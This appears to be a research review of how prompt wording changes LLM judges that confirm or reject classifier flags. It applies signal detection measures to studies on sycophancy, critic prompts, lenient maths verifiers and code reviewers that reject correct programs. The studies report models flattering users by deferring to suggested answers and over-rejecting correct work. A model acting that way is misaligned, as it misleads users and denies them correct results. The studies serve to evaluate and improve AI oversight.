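The counts below are calculated from the published rates for the 60 audited labels on each of the four themes the critic reviewed. The F1 scores come from a separate estimate for the whole collection. F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of relevant emails that received the label, and a perfect score is 1.

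| Theme | Wrong labels overturned | Correct labels overturned | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market appeal | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The critic overturned 67 of the 88 wrong labels and 12 of the 152 correct ones, so it was telling wrong labels from correct ones, not just rejecting more often. On the mentoring theme, about 81% of the surviving labels were correct, up from 47%.

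More than half of the labels the critic wrongly overturned came from that theme, where it overturned a quarter of the correct labels. The prompt instructed the critic to be especially suspicious of self-described mentors, which may have caused these errors, but the theme's definition was also hard to apply.

Naming an error didn't guarantee that the critic would find it, either. For policy compliance, the human auditor found about ten labels that rested on a debate about the rules, but the critic cited this problem for only about five of the labels it overturned.

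Dunivin and colleagues didn't run a critic without the list of errors, so some of the improvement may come from reading each email again. They also used the same audited labels to identify the errors and to test the critic, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new emails. The F1 scores partly depend on these labels too.

An early draft of the prompt had a rigid decision tree, which seemed to distract the critic from checking whether any reason for the label still stood, so they replaced it with a few short rules. They recommend naming only the mistakes that recur, because a prompt written to cover every unusual case becomes long and less reliable.

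### "Do not be sycophantic"

A prompt can also name an error without explaining it. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested the instruction "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." Six models answered 500 yes-or-no questions from debate websites, such as whether video games make children smarter. After each question, the user suggested an answer with varying certainty, from "It might be the case" to "It is certainly the case", or suggested the opposite.

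The questions have no agreed answers, so the researchers measured how far the suggestion moved the model:

> S = log₁₀ [ (P(yes | user suggests yes) + τ) / (P(yes | user suggests no) + τ) ]

P(yes | user suggests yes) is the share of questions the model answers with yes when the user suggests yes. The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the suggestion had no effect. A score of 1 means the model said yes ten times as often when the user suggested yes, and a negative score means the model moved away from the user's suggestion.

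The instruction reduced the effect for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but didn't remove it. It helped least when users were most certain, which was when it was needed most. Llama 4 Scout followed the user more with the instruction than without it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further towards contradicting the user.

The researchers also tested a counterfactual method that made the model reason in five steps. It noted what the user had suggested, asked itself what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, considered which side was more plausible, stated what it would answer without the suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The researchers gave it ten worked examples. The final answer agreed with the user in half of them, so the examples didn't teach the model to contradict people.

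The table shows the effect of suggestions made with high certainty. The scores without mitigation are averages of the published results for four kinds of phrasing.

| Model | No mitigation | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

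Llama's score of 0.66 means it said yes about four and a half times as often when the user suggested yes. With the counterfactual method, the two rates were nearly equal. Haiku was already contradicting confident users. When users sounded only fairly sure, the method created a new problem by lowering Haiku's score from almost exactly zero to −0.24.

A model that always answered yes would also score zero, but the models still gave a mix of answers. In a further test, real evidence for or against a claim still changed Sonnet's answers, so the method hadn't made it ignore everything in the prompt.

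The comparison doesn't show that counterfactual reasoning made the difference. Models given only the bare instruction had to answer in one word, while the counterfactual prompt added examples and room to reason to the same instruction. The test also can't measure accuracy, and a model can be independent of the user and still be wrong.

Still, the method suggests a more useful instruction than "do not defer to the classifier". A prompt could ask the judge what verdict it would give if the classifier had cleared the transcript, and tell it to explain any difference by pointing to the text.

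### Finding the named error where it is absent

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that naming an error can make a judge report it too often. The researchers planted one of three errors in some step-by-step arguments about the morality of a pictured scene. They removed a necessary step (an omission), made one step contradict another, or added a detail that wasn't in the picture or the description (a hallucination). People had checked that the remaining arguments had none of these errors.

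A judge then read the arguments with one of three prompts. The generic prompt asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three errors and asked which, if any, was present. The targeted prompt also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing. The study usually used GPT-5.2 as the judge for this kind of labelling.

| Prompt | Error-free arguments faulted | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
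|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Taxonomy | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Targeted | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Defining the three errors helped the judge catch more of each without increasing false accusations. When the prompt singled out omissions, the judge caught another 11% of them, but it faulted half of the sound arguments instead of a fifth. It also caught fewer contradictions and hallucinations, possibly because it reported some of them as omissions.

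The type of error probably made this worse, because every argument leaves something unsaid and a judge looking for a missing premise can nearly always find one. Even among the people who checked the error-free arguments, most disagreements were about possible omissions. A contradiction or an invented detail is more definite, but the researchers did not test whether naming one of those would have raised false accusations as much.

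When a judge reviews flags, the error named in its prompt would often be the detector's. Suppose the company tells its judge that the classifier often mistakes quoted threats for real ones. If the judge then mistook half of the 60 real violations for innocent quotation, it would reject 30 correct flags. No experiment has measured this for flags, but Dunivin and colleagues' losses on the mentoring theme would fit this pattern.

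Models may also report familiar errors too often, even when the prompt doesn't name them. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined cases where models rejected correct code. The models most often claimed a logic error, but they also invented requirements and frequently reported nonexistent boundary errors, such as "less than" where the code needs "less than or equal to". The study suggests that models may assume a bug is present because it is common, and recommends prompts that separate possible risks from confirmed violations. Listing common bugs in the prompt could strengthen this habit, though the study's results don't establish that.

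A warning may also name a bias that the judge doesn't have. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges tended to prefer answers padded with filler, but Claude preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o hardly leaned either way. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges usually chose it. A warning against favouring long answers addresses a real bias in the first three judges, but it might make Claude undervalue a complete answer.

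The company with 200 flagged transcripts would do best to start with the mistakes it has found in its own false alarms. The taxonomy result suggests defining several of these mistakes together rather than singling out one. Each definition should also include cases the mistake does not cover. For example, a user who quotes a threat and then adopts it has made a threat.

Whenever the judge rejects a flag, the company could also require it to name the mistake and quote the words that show it, much as Dunivin and colleagues' critic had to name its error type. Staff could then reread a sample of these rejections. If the judge often reports innocent quotation when the user is making a threat, the instruction is leading it to find the named mistake where there is none.

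## Do these instructions improve judgement or only make rejection more likely?

In studies that measure both kinds of error, general instructions mostly make a model more likely to give one verdict and hardly improve its ability to tell right cases from wrong ones. Detailed descriptions of a mistake are the main exception. An accuracy score combines these two effects, but a short calculation can separate them.

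### Two numbers for one judge

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, models a judge as scoring the strength of the evidence for each flag and confirming every flag that scores above a cut-off. Correct flags tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' average scores, and the decision threshold is the cut-off.

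Let H be the share of right flags that the judge confirms and F the share of wrong flags that it confirms. Then:

> d' = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.30) is −0.52. The first formula measures discrimination, d', which is 0 when a judge confirms wrong flags as often as right ones. The second measures the threshold, c, which is negative when a judge confirms readily and rises as the judge demands more evidence.

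In a new set of invented results for the 200 flagged transcripts, the judge with the plain prompt confirms 57 of the 60 violations and 98 of the 140 false alarms, so H is 0.95, F is 0.70, and d' is 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. With either of two revised prompts, it confirms only 42 of the false alarms.

| Prompt | Violations confirmed (of 60) | False alarms confirmed (of 140) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
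| Plain | 57 | 98 | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Revised prompt A | 54 | 42 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Revised prompt B | about 43 | 42 | 1.12 | −0.04 |

Prompt B only moves the threshold. With d' still at 1.12 and F at 0.30, z(H) has to be 1.12 − 0.52 = 0.60, so the judge confirms about 43 violations. Prompt A moves the threshold and also improves discrimination. If the company made the judge with Prompt A more lenient until it confirmed 57 violations again, it would confirm only about 61 false alarms, compared with 98 under the plain prompt.

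A test on the 140 false alarms alone can't distinguish A from B, because they differ only on the violations, where A makes 6 false rejections and B makes about 17.

Even prompt A is not always the best choice. Suppose a missed violation costs the company k times as much as a false confirmation. The total cost of each prompt's errors is then:

> plain: 3k + 98
>
> A: 6k + 42
>
> B: 17k + 42

Prompt B's errors do less total harm than the plain prompt's only if a missed violation is less than 4 times as bad as a false confirmation. Prompt A's errors do less harm than the plain prompt's until that ratio reaches about 19. A company that considers a missed violation 50 times as bad should keep the plain prompt, or use A and find a way to lower its threshold.

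The formulas make the simplifying assumption that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. They also fail when a judge confirms all or none of the flags in a group, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number confirmed and 1 to the total, so 60 out of 60 becomes 60.5 out of 61.

### What naming an error did to discrimination

Two of the earlier experiments on named errors have enough published figures for this calculation. H is the share of real faults or harmful posts that the model flagged, and F is the share of faultless or harmless items that it flagged.

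| Test | Prompt | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing steps in arguments | Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| | Three errors defined | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| | Missing steps singled out | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Hate speech | Plain | 80.0% | 8.9% | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| | Instruction, examples and reasoning | 77.6% | 1.6% | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Misinformation | Plain | 92.0% | 10.2% | 2.68 | −0.07 |
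| | Instruction only | 89.6% | 7.3% | 2.71 | 0.10 |
| | Instruction, examples and reasoning | 89.6% | 4.2% | 2.99 | 0.23 |

In *Critical or Compliant?*, defining three errors made the judge much better at telling arguments with a missing step from sound ones. Singling out missing steps then made it somewhat worse at this and lowered its threshold, so it accused more arguments of every kind.

Gligorić and colleagues found mixed results. Explaining the difference between using and mentioning a false claim changed d' by only 0.04 for misinformation, so that instruction mostly made GPT-4 less likely to flag text. Adding examples and step-by-step reasoning brought a larger improvement, though the hate-speech figures have wide margins of error.

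The best figures for actual flags come from Dunivin and colleagues' email critic, whose results give a d' of about 2.1. That is good discrimination for a second stage, though the list of errors may not account for all of it.

### General instructions and stated base rates

Broad behavioural instructions have mainly moved the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) calculated discriminability (d') and response bias (c) for 13 models that had to refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. The models were acting as assistants, not judges, so a refusal corresponds to a confirmed flag.

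The researchers wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing harmful requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. They wrote three versions of each priority: a vague one that only named it, an explicit one that defined when it applied, and a third that added instructions for unclear cases, much like telling a judge to reject when unsure.

| Version of the prompt | Average d' | Average c |
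|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a default for unclear cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

A model with the first pair of values would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With the last pair, it would refuse 80% and 5.8%. The clearer prompts made the models more likely to refuse both kinds of request, and the small differences in d' could be due to chance.

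Discrimination depended much more on the model than on the prompt's wording. Among the ten models that answered the same 850 requests, d' ranged from 0.98 to 3.02. Prompts that stressed direct answers had an average d' of 2.46, 0.21 higher than prompts that stressed evidence. A company whose judge confuses right flags with wrong ones may therefore gain more from a better model than from better wording.

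The study has two weak points. It tested the three most capable models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and it used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to sort the answers into refusals and other responses. A person who checked 105 of the final labels agreed with 72 of them.

Telling a judge how often flags are right also seems to shift its threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to recognise texts written by AI. Raising the stated share of such texts from 20% to 80% made the models more willing to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Discrimination changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Stating that 30% of the flags are right may therefore give the judge a more sensible threshold, but the company shouldn't expect it to read transcripts better.

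Shahriar and colleagues also found that changing the stated goal rarely made models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Models asked to identify violations of secure coding guidelines caught 16 percentage points more vulnerabilities on average than with a neutral prompt. But in seven of the eight models, neither this wording nor its opposite, which asked them to verify that the code followed the guidelines, raised detection by more than it raised false alarms.

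These models could barely tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones, so there was little ability for an instruction to bring out. Half the functions in the test set were vulnerable and half were fixed, and when the prompt mentioned the code's author or an earlier verdict, only 49% to 55% of the functions the models flagged were vulnerable.

### Verifiers that become lenient after a repair

A judge's threshold can also shift without an instruction to change it. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) studied verifiers, which are judges that check work for errors. In this study, they read step-by-step solutions to maths problems and reported whether each contained a mistake. The verifiers saw no flag, so a false alarm here means reporting a mistake in a correct solution.

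In the main condition, the context already contained a finished exchange in which the model had audited a solution to a different problem and a user had then asked it to repair what it found. In the control condition, the earlier exchange was the same length but involved no audit. Both conditions used the same instructions and the same new solution.

| Verifier | False alarms with no earlier exchange | Change after audit and repair, compared with the control |
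|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −3.6 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | 69.1% | −8.8 points |

The researchers repeated the test with five wordings of the audit instruction. False alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran the same conditions on 929 faulty solutions to find out whether the verifiers had become better or only more lenient. The decision threshold, c, moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. No change in d', which measures how well a verifier distinguishes correct from faulty solutions, remained significant after correction. However, most of the estimated changes in d' were slightly positive, and the margin of error in this design is twice as large for a change in d' as for a change in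 c, so the verifiers may have improved by an amount too small to detect.

The extra leniency was useful here. Compared with judging without an earlier exchange, the audit and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points in the three models, and lowered detection of faulty solutions by only 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. One researcher read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 of them to be simply wrong. In one, Ministral flagged a step about a lemon harvest but wrote that the calculation was correct.

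The benefit depended on how often the verifier raised false alarms to begin with. With reasoning on, the two Qwen models wrongly flagged only about 6% of correct solutions before the earlier exchange was added. The exchange still made them more lenient, but the average of their accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions no longer rose significantly.

The effect of an explicit request for leniency varied widely between models. It cut Ministral's false alarms by 13.9 points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 4.1, but the change for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be due to chance. No such wording had much effect on two Gemma models, so the researchers excluded them before the main test. In one of them, the audit and repair slightly raised false alarms. The researchers tested no closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic.

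Wording could also make the judge worse at telling correct flags from wrong ones. Some prompts told the Qwen models that a repair would follow the audit, and who would carry it out. In all 13 comparisons where such a statement changed d' significantly, d' fell. A developer could therefore weaken the judge's discrimination by adding a sentence about what happens to confirmed flags.

The results also suggest that a company should start a new conversation for each flag. If the judge audits all 200 transcripts in one conversation, the earlier audits may shift its threshold for the later ones.

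### Asking a reviewer to explain and repair

Longer review prompts have pushed models the other way, toward finding fault with correct code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave models a programming task description and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the description. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 22.0% when also asked to explain its answer, and 11.0% when asked to explain and repair any fault.

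Every program in the test was correct, so the only error Jin and Chen could record was rejecting a correct program. They would have missed any improvement in GPT-4o's ability to catch faults, so the result can't show whether the model's judgement got worse overall. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, they paired each correct program with a faulty version, so they could also count the faulty programs it accepted. The table shows GPT-4o's errors on the 164 HumanEval pairs.

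| Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 43 | 4 | 2.55 | −0.65 |
| With explanation and repair | 120 | 0 | 2.13 | −1.68 |

The values of d' and c are calculated from the counts, with a rejection as the positive answer. The threshold clearly moved, since GPT-4o rejected almost three times as many correct programs with the longer prompt, while its rejections of faulty ones rose only from 160 to the maximum of 164. It is less certain that discrimination fell. GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs with the longer prompt, but its true rate of accepting them could be anywhere from zero to about 2%, so d' is poorly determined.

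With the longer prompt, the judge accepted 4 fewer faulty programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. On this set, which is evenly divided between correct and faulty programs, the longer prompt would be worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program did more than about 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In a project where most programs are correct, the difference in harm would have to be even larger.

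The effect differed in other models. Gemini 2.0 Flash became only slightly stricter. When Mistral Small 3.1 had to explain its answer without proposing a repair, it became more lenient on HumanEval, rejecting fewer correct programs (31.1% instead of 35.9%) but accepting more faulty ones (14.6% instead of 6.7%). When Llama 3.1 8B had to explain and repair, it rejected ten more correct programs and accepted one more faulty one on a set of 40 pairs, so it became worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

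Jin and Chen's first study also proposed two prompts to make the model less strict. One had the model list what the task required and check the program against the list. The other had it describe what the program should do and what it did, and compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs rose to 72.0% and 85.4%. These tests again included no faulty programs, so the prompts may have improved the model's judgement or only made it more likely to accept any program.

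Asking for a repair in the same answer usually made code reviewers stricter, while a repair earlier in the conversation made the maths verifiers more lenient. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell what caused the difference. Still, it means a developer can't safely predict from a prompt's wording whether a judge will become stricter or more lenient.

### Refusing good corrections along with bad ones

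The same problem arises in research on sycophancy. A user's correction is like a detector's flag in that it may be right or wrong. An assistant that became better at telling right corrections from wrong ones would accept more of the right ones or fewer of the wrong ones, while an assistant that only became more resistant to correction would accept fewer of both.

Shapira and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong answers and acceptance of well-supported ones fell together in four current models. They found the same link in open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.90. In those models, they tried changing the internal activity directly as well as adding system messages.

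Training a model to resist users can make it reject most correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user hesitantly suggesting the right answer. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. Models using step-by-step reasoning accepted more, 75.2% in one case, but the method did poorly at preventing sycophancy.

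*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested methods applied during training and during use. It reports that reducing one kind of acceptance often reduced the other, even when the researchers optimised for both goals together. The two behaviours seem to rely on overlapping parts of the model, though the overlap varies between models and tasks.

An instruction can also make a model less willing to commit to correct answers. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), an instruction against sycophancy reduced by up to 6.5 points the rate at which a user's false belief turned correct answers into wrong ones. But with reasoning off, it also led DeepSeek and Doubao to replace correct answers with uncertain ones, at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%. If a judge may answer CANNOT CONFIRM, a count of false rejections will miss this loss,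 so developers should count those answers separately for right and wrong flags.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: giving in to a wrong objection and correcting one's own mistake look like a single tendency only when the model has too little room to finish reasoning. With longer replies, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect. A short reply limit may therefore explain some of the trade-offs in other studies, but it can't explain all of them, since Mazaheri and Mazaheri still found a shift in the threshold and no gain in discrimination when their verifiers could reason.

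### A test a team could run

A team can test what the three instructions do to its own judge, but it needs correct flags as well as wrong ones, preferably on matched items. For each violation, the team could find a harmless conversation of similar length on the same subject and show the judge both with the same flag. The judge then can't succeed by reacting to the subject alone. Without correct flags, the team would miss a problem like the one in Liu and Gao's check, where the model also refuted 45% of the true alarms.

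Each of the three instructions can be present or absent, which gives eight possible prompts. Running all eight lets the team estimate each instruction's effect from four pairs of prompts that differ only in that instruction. It also shows whether two instructions work better or worse together than separately. Permission to reject might add nothing once the prompt contains a warning, or the two together might raise the threshold for accepting a flag too far.

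A prompt that omits an instruction should have a neutral sentence of about the same length in its place, such as "The transcript is in plain text, and its messages appear in the order in which the participants sent them." This control matters because almost any change to a prompt can change verdicts. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's preliminary tests, a plain restatement of the task raised false alarms in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 6.8 points. In *Represented but misread*, the mere presence of a sentence about base rates shifted the threshold.

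The judge should also read every item without a flag, to show which verdict it tends to favor and how much the flag changes its verdicts. The team can repeat this run with the instruction that names the failure mode, reworded so that it doesn't mention the classifier. If the instruction changes verdicts as much without a flag as with one, it has changed how strict the judge is in general, with little effect on how much the judge defers to the flag.

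Each instruction should be tested in several wordings. Gupta and Tanwisuth used three, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that they could not safely interpret any of their detailed comparisons from one wording. The team should keep the model and its settings fixed, including the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature changes only the decision threshold and found that raising it also changed discrimination.

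### Counting the verdicts that change

Because every prompt runs on the same items, the team can compare prompts with McNemar's test, which Shahriar and colleagues also used. The test uses only the items on which two prompts give different verdicts. If the prompts were equally good, switching from one to the other would be as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one.

When all n changed verdicts go in the same direction, the probability of such a one-sided result in either direction is:

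> p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

Five verdict changes, all in the same direction, give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.03125, so six is the fewest that reaches the usual 5% level. If one verdict changes the other way, the team needs eight in the main direction, and if two do, it needs ten.

The team should run the test separately on right and wrong flags. In the 200-transcript example, prompt B loses 14 violations that the plain prompt confirmed. If no verdict changes the other way, p is about 0.0001. Prompt A loses three, which gives a p of 0.25 under the same assumption, so the team couldn't tell whether prompt A tends to lose violations.

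The team needs many right flags to detect small losses. Suppose a prompt makes the judge reject 5% of the right flags it used to confirm, with no changes in the other direction. A test with 120 such flags would produce six changes on average and reach significance at the 5% level 56% of the time. With 200 flags, it would do so 94% of the time.

Running many comparisons also makes it more likely that one looks significant by chance. If the team compares the neutral version with each instruction alone and with all three together, on both kinds of flag, it runs eight tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by eight, which raises the number of changes needed, all in one direction, from six to nine.

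Many verdicts can change between two prompts without a significant net difference. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed code to a senior security engineer instead of a junior developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on 27 vulnerable functions, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. The difference is not significant on McNemar's test (p = 0.70), because the test measures only the net change. Running the same prompt twice would show how many verdicts change without any new wording.

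McNemar's test also can't show whether discrimination improved, because it covers only one kind of flag at a time. To find out, the team has to calculate d' for each prompt and estimate the uncertainty of the difference, for instance by repeatedly resampling its items and recalculating. If the runs with the plain prompt and prompt A were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in d' from 1.12 to 1.81 would be about −0.1 to 1.4. Using the same items for both prompts usually narrows this interval, but 200 transcripts may still be too few.

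After choosing a prompt, the team should test it again on items that weren't used to write or select it. A wording can fit the first set by luck, as Liu and Gao found when their best instruction failed to replicate. The new set should be a random sample of the classifier's real flags, with the usual mix of right and wrong ones, because matched pairs may be harder than everyday cases. Before the run, the team should write down how many false confirmations it would accept to avoid one missed violation. It can then total each prompt's errors, counting each missed violation as that many false confirmations, as in the example, and keep the old prompt if the new one's total is higher.

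## What works when an instruction in the prompt does not?

If a judge still follows wrong flags after several rewordings of the prompt, the developer can change the procedure instead. The judge can read the item without the flag, or reach a verdict before seeing it. A separate call can check the flag's claims first, or different calls can argue for and against the flag. The table shows what each procedure would involve for the 200 flagged transcripts.

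| Procedure | Steps | Calls for 200 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | The judge reads the transcript and the flag, then decides | 200 |
| Blind judging | The judge decides without the flag, and software combines the verdict with the flag | 200 |
| Commit first | The judge decides without the flag, then sees it and keeps or changes the verdict | 400 |
| Separate check | One call checks the flag's claims, and another reads the results and decides | 400 |
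| Opposing cases | One call argues for the flag, one argues against it, and a third decides | 600 |

Later calls also tend to cost more than earlier ones because their input includes the transcript again, plus the earlier calls' output.

### Eight ways to present the same notes

Liu and Gao compared several of these procedures with plain rewording. Their judges had checked most false alarms about C and C++ functions but accepted many false clearances, so the researchers looked for a presentation that would make judges check clearances too. The table shows how each one changed deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions when the notes contained false clearances.

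| Presentation | Functions used | Change in detection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge to quote the code before relying on a note | First set | +11 |
| Recast clearances as claims to verify | First set | +18 |
| Remove all clearances and keep the complaints | First set | No effect |
| Print each line of code that a note cites | First set | No effect |
| Check claims in a separate call and withhold the refuted ones | Development set | +6 |
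| Check claims in a separate call and show the refuted ones | Development set | +13 |
| Commit to a verdict before seeing the notes | Development set | +5 |
| Commit, then see the checked notes | Development set | +6 |

Detection rose from 64% to 82% when each guarantee was reworded to begin with "to verify: the tool reports". The judge caught 16 functions that it had previously missed, and missed only one that it had caught before (p = 0.001 after correction for the four presentations compared).

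On 192 new pairs of functions, the same wording raised detection only from 38% to 45%. Of the 66 vulnerable functions with false clearances, the judge caught ten more but missed five it had caught before, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30).

The first result was probably inflated because Liu and Gao had chosen the best of four presentations using the same 83 functions on which they measured it. The gain was also suspiciously large. The judge had caught 75% of those functions with true notes, so the new wording appeared to do more than undo the harm from false notes. On the new functions, false clearances had lowered the catch rate by only nine points, so there was less to recover.

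Printing the cited code didn't help, even when the printed line plainly contradicted the note beside it. The judge didn't use the code unless the prompt asked for a check.

### Checking the claims in a separate call

After the failed replication, Liu and Gao compared four procedures on a separate development set, chose one, and fixed their hypotheses before running it once on 300 unseen pairs. The chosen procedure works as follows:

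1. One call reads the code and the analyser's claims. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides it.
2. Software keeps the confirmed claims, marks the unclear ones, and moves the refuted ones under a heading that tells the judge the code contradicts them.
3. A second call reads the code with this annotated list and gives the verdict.

For deepseek-chat, detection under false clearances rose from 54% to 66% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 5 to 19 points). The judge detected 23 functions it had previously missed and missed six it had previously detected. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141. Accuracy with true notes didn't change.

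The result for qwen-plus was weaker. It disputed notes no more often than before, and its detection rose from 78% to 84%. With true notes, the share of vulnerable functions it caught fell by five percentage points. Both changes could be due to chance.

Showing the refuted claims worked better on the development set than withholding them. Liu and Gao suggest that explicitly contradicting a claim corrects the judge, while leaving it out doesn't. But a refuted clearance also shows where a check is missing, and that is often the vulnerability. This may be why deepseek-chat did better with refuted false notes (66%) than with plain true ones (about 60%).

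If the flag were wrong, the clue would instead point towards rejection. That is useful when the check is right, but deepseek-chat's checking call had wrongly refuted 45% of true alarms. If a similar check had the same error rate on the 60 real violations, the judge would see 27 of them with a statement that the transcript contradicts the flag. The judge might then defer to the checker instead of the classifier.

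A separate check also needs the classifier to give a reason for its flag, such as a quotation and the rule it breaks. If the classifier returns only the word "violation", the company would first have to make it give one. The checking call can be short because it returns only a status and a quotation for each claim.

### Hiding the flag

Blind judging is the simplest way to keep a judge from deferring to a flag. The judge gets the policy and the transcript but isn't told that the transcript was flagged. Some evidence suggests that this works better than telling a model to be suspicious. According to Liu and Gao, *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that removing false safety claims from code comments protected vulnerability detectors better than an instruction to distrust the comments.

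Hiding a verdict also loses whatever it would have contributed. When Liu and Gao removed the clearances from true notes, the share of vulnerable functions the judge caught fell by ten points (p = 0.021). Removing false clearances didn't help the judge, perhaps because an operation listed without a complaint still looked safe.

Shah and colleagues' test on outdated RFCs allows a more direct comparison. Half of the replacements were missing from the record, and one version of the prompt presented the record as an unverified note. The totals below are sums of the published counts.

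| Judge | Faults caught, record hidden (of 48) | Faults caught, unverified note | Valid citations rejected, record hidden (of 48) | Valid citations rejected, unverified note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 42 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 48 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 41 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 26 | 6 | 1 |

For the first three judges, hiding the record was clearly no better than labelling it as unverified, even though the record was so poor. Without the record, Gemma caught more faults but also rejected more valid citations.

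A more complete record would be worth showing even without a warning. Let g be the share of replacements missing from the record, q the share of those that the judge still catches when it sees the record, and b the share of all replacements that it catches with the record hidden. If the judge catches every replacement that the record lists, as these judges nearly did, showing the record catches more when

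> (1 − g) + g × q > b, or equivalently g < (1 − b) / (1 − q)

For Gemini, q is 1/24 and b is 43/48, so the record is worth showing only if it omits fewer than about one in nine replacements. The limit is about one in fifteen for GPT-5.5, but more than one in three for Claude and Gemma. A judge that already reads well without help gains little from an outside verdict, so it should see one only if the source is very reliable. These limits don't account for false alarms, which the record also reduced.

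For the 200 transcripts, hiding a bare flag from the judge removes only the 30% starting point. If the classifier also returns a confidence score, hiding its output withholds more information, but software can still use the score after the judge has decided.

Suppose 67 flags have a high score and 40 of those are right, while 133 have a low score and 20 are right. A blind judge confirms 90% of violations and 30% of false alarms in both groups. In the high-score group, it confirms 36 violations and about 8 false alarms, so 82% of its confirmations are right. In the low-score group, it confirms 18 violations and about 34 false alarms, so only 35% are right. The company could accept the first group and send the second to staff. The 82% would be too high if the same transcripts confused both the classifier and the judge.

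### Deciding before seeing the flag

A judge can commit to a verdict before it sees the flag. In Liu and Gao's version, the judge first audited the function without the tool's notes. It then received the notes, with a warning that the tool "is sometimes wrong", and had to quote the code for every note that affected its verdict. Its instructions were to keep its first verdict unless a note it had confirmed gave a concrete reason to change.

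The idea comes partly from research on people. Liu and Gao cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who reported in *To Trust or to Think* that people over-relied on an AI's advice less often when they had to decide before seeing it.

For deepseek-chat, committing first was the only procedure that made true notes measurably more useful, raising accuracy by five points (p = 0.023). It did little against false clearances, and adding the separate check didn't provide both benefits. Liu and Gao didn't run it on their final test set.

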